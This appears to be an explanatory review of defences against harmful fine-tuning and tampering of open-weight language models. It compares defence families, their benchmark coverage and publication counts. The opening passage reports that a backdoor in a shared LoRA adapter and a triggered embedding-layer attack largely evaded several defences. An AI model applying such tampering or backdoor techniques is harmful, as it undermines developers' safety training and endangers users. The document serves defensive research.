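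Safe LoRA barely weakened a backdoor hidden in a shared LoRA adapter, lowering its success rate by at most about four percentage points from around 90% or more. Defences applied before fine-tuning did no better against a later attack on the embedding layer, which converts words into numbers. In tests of Vaccine, RepNoise and BEA, each on three models with three triggers, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in 24 of the 27 cases and 98% of the time in the other three. None of these defences was designed for such an attack, so the results show how narrow their protection is but are weak evidence of how they handle ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

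None of the experiments combined two defences, so they don't show whether a hardened model, a restricted training method and a final repair work better together. The survey describes Vaccine and Lisa as complementary because they act at different stages, but it gives no results for the pair.

The models tested were also small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the larger ones that companies offer for fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues failed to reproduce one attack that others had found to work on larger models. The smallest model had no safety training to protect.

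### Tests before a model's release

Developers could run tests of this kind before they publish a model's weights, but few have reported doing so. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports available up to October 2025 for ten widely downloaded language model families released that year, one from each organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's report for gpt-oss described tests in which someone had deliberately fine-tuned the model for harm. None of the image and video models they examined had such a test.

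The gpt-oss tests measured how dangerous the model could become, not whether a defence holds. According to Huang and colleagues, they showed that harmful fine-tuning slightly increased the risks in biology and computer security. A developer can use such a result to decide whether to release a model, even one with no special protection.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have run tests without reporting them. They suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may have no effective ones. The *TamperBench* results support the last explanation, at least for resistance training. Those results do not explain the lack of reported tests, since a developer can attack its own model even if it has no defence.

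### Families without a comparable test

The table shows how much of each family these shared tests cover. It excludes comparisons that teams ran to promote their own defences, such as the tests for *Surgery* and TRACE.

| Family | Shared test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | None | A common attack on models that lack the knowledge |
| Training against simulated attacks | *TamperBench* | Newer methods such as PATCHER |
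| Making harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating | *TamperBench*, for SDD only | CTRAP, SEAM, SpecDef and gradient sealing |
| Changing the fine-tuning method | Lifecycle survey, for Lisa and SaLoRA | One attack and dataset for all methods |
| Screening and auditing | None | A shared set of harmful and honest jobs |
| Repair | Lifecycle survey, for Antidote and Safe LoRA | Ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and newer methods such as TRACE |

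The *TamperBench* software could test filtered models, but the team chose to study refusals. A common test of filtering would also have to measure factual accuracy and specify how much data the attacker has.

A common test for self-defeating models would have to include attacks that use no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and SEAM fail against some of these attacks too. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also covers attacks of this kind.

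Screening and auditing are the hardest to include in the same comparison, because a filter or an auditor can wrongly reject an honest customer's job as well as let an attack through, and a harmful score measures only the second kind of error. The fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues assembled for their auditing agent could be the start of a shared test, but it would need many more honest jobs.

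## Why some families have fewer papers than others

Research on these defences is spread as unevenly as the testing. The selective table in Huang and colleagues' survey, with entries up to February 2026, lists 38 defences: one applied during pretraining, 11 during alignment, 17 during fine-tuning and nine afterwards to repair the model.

The 17 fine-tuning-stage defences divide into four groups. About eight restrict how training can change the model, four mix in safety data, three filter or weight the customer's data, and two change the prompt. The survey's text sorts 16 of them this way but doesn't place *Surgery*, which belongs in the first group because it limits changes in the model's attention. BEA could go in two groups because it adds both safety examples and a trigger in the prompt.

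| Group | First entry | Entries | Entries in the group's first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Deep Ignorance, August 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment stage | Vaccine, February 2024 | 11 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning stage: restricting changes | LDIFS, August 2023 | 8 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning stage: mixing in safety data | SafeInstr, September 2023 | 4 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning stage: filtering or weighting data | SEAL, October 2024 | 3 | 2 |
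| Fine-tuning stage: changing the prompt | BEA, February 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair | Security vectors, November 2023 | 9 | 3 |

Huang and colleagues don't explain why the counts differ, so any explanation has to be inferred from the dates, test set-ups and some remarks on computational overhead in their survey.

### What the table leaves out

Huang and colleagues also keep a public reading list, which can be used to check how selective the table is. A copy from February 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* (2024), has nine alignment-stage papers, 17 fine-tuning-stage papers and 12 repair papers, with no pretraining class. Repair has more papers than the alignment stage on this list, but fewer in the later table.

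The change occurred because the table omits five repair papers that were on the list and adds two older papers, on security vectors and RESTA. Combining the table and the list gives one pretraining paper, 12 for the alignment stage, 19 for the fine-tuning stage and 14 for repair. The fine-tuning stage has the most papers in all three counts, but the order of the alignment and repair stages depends on which papers Huang and colleagues chose to include.

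The table also includes little recent work, with 28 entries from 2024 and only six from 2025. A copy of the list from the end of 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, has 107 lines under defences, 64 of them dated 2025. Some lines are repeats, but the table clearly underrepresents 2025. Neither this copy nor a more recent one, Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, divides the defences by stage. The more recent copy lists 179 resources in total, including attacks, interpretability studies and other reading lists.

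The search method probably reduced the pretraining count. Huang and colleagues searched for terms such as "harmful fine-tuning" and "tampering attack", chose 14 early papers as seeds, and then looked for newer papers that cited them. None of the seeds was about pretraining, so they could easily have missed a study of filtered training data that never mentions fine-tuning attacks. They also included only papers that fit their threat model, in which a customer uploads data to a provider, whereas research on filtering mostly concerns released weights and dangerous knowledge. They acknowledge that they may have missed papers because of their keywords and that one author did all the collecting.

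That author, Tiansheng Huang, also co-wrote the papers on nine of the 38 defences in the table. Five are at the alignment stage (Vaccine, Booster, Targeted Vaccine, CTRAP and Pharmacist), two are at the fine-tuning stage (Lisa and Surgery) and two are repair methods (Antidote and Panacea). He and his collaborators account for nearly half of the alignment-stage entries. Without these nine defences, the alignment stage would have six entries and repair would have seven.

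### Defences that fit more than one family

Huang and colleagues class latent adversarial training (LAT) as repair, although they note that it has exactly the same mathematical formulation as Vaccine, which they put at the alignment stage. *TamperBench* tests LAT as a protection that developers build in before release. Moving LAT to the alignment stage would raise that stage's count from 11 to 12 and lower the count for repair from nine to eight.

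Two more of the repair methods need control of the customer's training run. The provider has to switch security vectors on during training, and Wang and colleagues' Panacea computes its perturbation at every training step. If both moved to the fine-tuning stage and LAT to the alignment stage, only six repair methods would remain. The number of repair papers therefore ranges from six to 14 depending on the classification and the list, so a difference of two between repair and the alignment stage needs no special explanation. The choice of classification and list does not as easily explain why there is only one pretraining entry and two prompt methods, or why the fine-tuning stage has the most papers.

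Some entries concern models other than text-only language models. LDIFS was designed for image classification, VLGuard protects models that process images and text, and one alignment-stage entry protects image generators.

### Papers from 2026

The number of 2026 papers depends on whether they are dated by first posting or by publication. Yi and colleagues first posted CTRAP in May 2025, but it appeared in the ACL proceedings in July 2026, alongside Tang and colleagues' OASIS. The survey's table uses the date of first posting, so CTRAP counts as a 2025 paper.

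The survey's reference list allows a rough tally by that rule. It contains 11 papers that propose a defence and have a preprint number from 2026. Sorted by title, or by content where the method is described above, they fall into these groups:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0 |
| Alignment | 1 (SpecDef) |
| Alignment and fine-tuning | 1 (Antibody) |
| Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Repair | 2 |
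| Title fits more than one stage | 3 |

The fine-tuning stage has the most papers here too, but the sample is small, ends in March and depends on what Huang and colleagues chose to cite. It omits two pretraining methods from 2026, Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering and Glarou and Jaggi's DETER. It also omits two alignment-stage methods from later that year, PATCHER (from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*) and gradient sealing, and two repair methods, TRACE and the safety direction adapter. The count of zero for pretraining therefore reflects the survey's scope more than a lack of research.

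Newer defences are no easier to classify. Nguyen and colleagues' Antibody changes both the safety training and the later fine-tuning, so it belongs in both families or needs its own. *Jailbreak to Protect*, which the Korean university KAIST announced in *A paper accepted to Proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), uses a temporary LoRA adapter as a buffer against harmful fine-tuning, according to its title. The method sounds similar to security vectors, which are classed as repair in the survey, but such a buffer would have to be in place during training.

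### Whether the smaller families are younger

The pretraining family may have few papers partly because it is new. Its only entry in the survey, Deep Ignorance, dates from August 2025, six months before the newest entry in the table. But six months after their first entries, the alignment stage had four entries, repair had three and the fine-tuning stage as a whole had five. The table includes few papers from 2025, so this comparison is somewhat biased against pretraining.

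By the survey's dates, repair is at least as old as the alignment stage. The first repair entry, on security vectors, appeared on 2 November 2023, three months before Vaccine, the first alignment-stage entry. RESTA, another repair method, followed Vaccine by only 17 days. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes defence research as having expanded from immunising models in advance to repairing them afterwards. That may describe where attention moved, but the first papers appeared in the opposite order.

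The survey's table omits Henderson and colleagues' 2023 work on self-destructing models, although the survey describes TAR as sharing a similar insight with it. Including that work could make the alignment stage the older family, but only by months, which is too little to explain much after more than two years of research.

The fine-tuning stage's head start accounts for little of its lead. Two of its entries, LDIFS and SafeInstr, appeared before the attack studies of October 2023, but the stage would still have 15 entries without them.

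Recency does not explain the small number of prompt methods. BEA and PTST appeared within a week of each other in February 2024, and the table lists no new prompt method from the next two years. Filtering and weighting the customer's data is the newest of the four fine-tuning-stage groups, beginning with SEAL in October 2024, which could partly explain why it has only three entries.

Some of the dates also follow the conference calendar. Six entries, four of them at the fine-tuning stage, are dated 5 October 2024, and all six link to OpenReview, where the ICLR conference takes submissions. A search for new papers just after a deadline will find a large batch at once, so a burst of entries is weak evidence of a sudden rise in interest.

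### The cost of an experiment

Cost better explains the small number of pretraining papers. The Deep Ignorance pretraining runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an ordinary fine-tuning run can take minutes. A research group with a few graphics cards can try dozens of fine-tuning methods but can't pretrain several models with billions of parameters. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, ran smaller studies, but their results may not hold for the models people use.

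The work each experiment requires also helps to explain why the fine-tuning stage has the most papers. Huang and colleagues advise researchers that methods acting during or after fine-tuning can more simply start from a model its developer has already aligned, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. For alignment-stage methods, they think it more reasonable to start from an unaligned model and do the safety training oneself. This adds a step to every experiment. LoRA limits the computation needed for the rest of the work, and at least 30 of the 38 entries used it in some of their tests.

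Repair can use the same ready-made models and often takes very little computation, so by the same argument it should have plenty of papers too. The resources required therefore don't explain why repair has about half as many entries as the fine-tuning stage.

Repair may have fewer papers because researchers assumed it meant repeating the full safety training, and so found it unpromising before anyone showed how little data it could need. This is speculation, though, and the first repair methods were already avoiding full retraining in 2023 and early 2024.

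Prompt methods are the clearest evidence that difficulty doesn't explain why every small family has few papers. PTST only changes the system prompt, so it is probably the easiest defence in the table to implement, yet its family has only two entries.

### Access to providers' systems and unpublished work

Most fine-tuning-stage research doesn't require access to a real service. Researchers can simulate the provider by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a dataset they have mixed with harmful examples. This works well for testing a new training algorithm, so lack of access has done little to slow research on methods that restrict changes to the model or mix in safety data.

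The usefulness of screening depends on what honest customers upload and how often the filter wrongly flags their data. Only providers have large collections of real fine-tuning jobs. Academic teams can build only small test sets, as Egler and colleagues did for their auditing agent. Outsiders also know little about the filters already in use. Huang and colleagues report in one place that OpenAI and Google adopted filters after the first attacks, but elsewhere write only that OpenAI "seems to be" using a moderation model. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service, so outsiders will have one fewer system to study.

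Companies have probably done more work on screening than they have published, since a detailed description of a filter would help attackers get around it. Work on pretraining may also be underreported, as several developers say they filter their data but give few details.

No public evidence suggests that unpublished work explains the paper counts of the other families, though a company could be using prompt methods or repair without saying so.

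### Early negative results

The best example of a discouraging result seems to have prompted more research rather than stopped it. In February 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that freezing safety-critical weights did not prevent the loss of safety. Within eight months, three other teams had proposed variations on the method (SPPFT, Freeze+ and ML-LR).

The survey describes the same pattern on a larger scale. After studies showed that early defences were sensitive to the learning rate and other settings, researchers developed more varied defences for use at the alignment stage, during fine-tuning and after it. Wang and colleagues used this kind of failure to justify their repair method, Panacea, arguing that the mainstream defences, which try to vaccinate a model in advance, are fragile and let the model learn harmful material within a few fine-tuning steps.

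Work on alignment-stage methods also continued after bad results. Qi and colleagues published their retests of RepNoise and TAR in late 2024, and Huang and colleagues write that the claims in that paper "have become very controversial". For 2025, the table has three alignment-stage entries and one repair entry. One of the three, CTRAP, addresses the problem that a capable model quickly relearns what a defence removes. Another, VAA, builds on Vaccine. It divides the alignment examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group, applies a different disturbance to each, and draws more training examples from whichever group the model is handling worse.

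Early failures also don't explain why the two smallest groups, pretraining filtering and prompt methods, have so few papers. Neither began with a well-known failure, and PTST, a prompt method, held up fairly well when Yi and colleagues retested it in 2025.

### Test set-ups that suit some designs

A new defence is easier to publish if its developers can reuse existing data, code and competing methods. The BeaverTails dataset appears in 16 of the 38 entries. It is more common at the alignment stage (seven of 11 entries) and in repair (five of nine) than at the fine-tuning stage (four of 17).

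A standard set-up favours methods that change only one part of the training. In the sequence from Vaccine to Targeted Vaccine to VAA, for example, each new version changes how the disturbance is applied and can use much the same data and the same two measures, harmful score and fine-tune accuracy. This may help explain why the alignment stage has so many entries even though each experiment requires an extra round of safety training.

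Pretraining filters don't fit this set-up because the harmful score doesn't measure what knowledge a model lacks. Data filters fit only partly, because neither measure counts the honest customers whose jobs a provider would reject.

Prompt methods fit the set-up well, so their low count needs another explanation, perhaps that there is less to vary. A new loss function can differ from an old one in many ways, but switching the system prompt is a very simple idea that leaves less room for a second paper. Reviewers may also find such a paper less impressive. Both explanations are guesses that the dates and costs cannot confirm.

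### Directions the survey calls under-explored

The survey's suggestions for future work give some idea of what may be missing. For prompts, it proposes designing the system prompts for alignment, fine-tuning and deployment together, so that the model learns the customer's task but not the harmful examples. For screening, it suggests trying newer outlier detection methods than the one in SAFT.

Defences based on preference data, which pairs a good and a bad answer to the same question, have been called "under-explored". Most defences improve supervised fine-tuning instead. Only two of the table's 38 entries are marked as using reinforcement learning from human feedback. One preference-based paper, on balancing safety and helpfulness, was on the February 2025 reading list but is not in the table.

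Computing requirements may explain why few papers study defences for tuning based on human feedback. The survey by Huang and colleagues says such research would be more practical and interest more people, but needs far more graphics memory and computing than supervised fine-tuning. The gap matters because cloud providers now sell preference-based and reinforcement-learning tuning as well as supervised tuning. It may be starting to close, since the survey cites two 2025 papers on defending against harmful reinforcement learning, including *Token Buncher*, but those papers address a different kind of attack from one that uses a dataset of bad preferences.

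Huang and colleagues also call for defences that need less compute and for methods that combine several stages, as Antibody does. Another 2026 paper in their references, *Q-realign*, combines repair with quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Huang and colleagues also want research into why so many methods, from RSN-Tune to Antidote, locate safety in a small subset of the model's weights. RSN-Tune, for example, trains only the safety weights that aren't also needed for general ability.

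The survey gives little space to defences at the pretraining stage and includes none in its suggestions for new defences. Yet its appendix attributes the harmful behaviour that fine-tuning brings out to developers' failure to filter their pretraining data. The omission is understandable because the survey is about fine-tuning services, and its authors say they are pessimistic about defending open-weight models, where a built-in protection such as filtering would matter most.

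### Many papers and mature methods

A family can have many papers because it works, because its experiments need few resources, or because nobody has found a satisfactory answer yet. Tests by other teams, stable results in different settings, and use in real products are better signs of maturity than the number of papers. The table compares these signs with how hard each method is for a developer or provider to implement.

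| Family | Entries | What it takes to implement | Outside tests and known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filtering | 1 | A new pretraining run | In use at several developers; mixed results in related tests on medicine and proteins |
| Alignment-stage defences | 11 | Extra safety training, once per model | Little protection against strong attacks in outside tests; no known use in major releases |
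| Restricting changes or mixing in safety data | 12 | New training code and extra computation for every job | Mostly tests by rival teams, with results that depend on the task and learning rate |
| Filtering or weighting data | 3 | From a classifier on each upload to a longer training run | Simple filters in use at large services, with few published error rates |
| Changing the prompt | 2 | Control of the prompt in every conversation | A few tests by rival teams, more consistent for PTST than for BEA |
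| Repair | 9 | A prepared patch or a short extra step per job | Mixed results in a small shared test and in tests by rival teams |

The number of papers on a family doesn't show how mature it is. Simple data filters are in regular use although few papers study them, while the alignment stage has 11 entries but no method that has held up well against an attacker with the weights. Researchers keep publishing in that family partly because earlier methods failed. The number of papers also doesn't show how hard a defence is to implement. Pretraining filtering is conceptually simple and adds less than 1% to the computation for one model, so a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway can adopt it much more easily than an academic group can study it.

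A small count also doesn't show that researchers have unfairly neglected a method. There may be only two prompt papers because researchers overlooked a useful defence that takes little compute, or because they quickly saw its main weakness, which is that harmful behaviour can return when the safety prompt is missing. A large retest of PTST across several models, customers' tasks and kinds of harmful data would help to settle this, and would take far less compute than another pretraining experiment.
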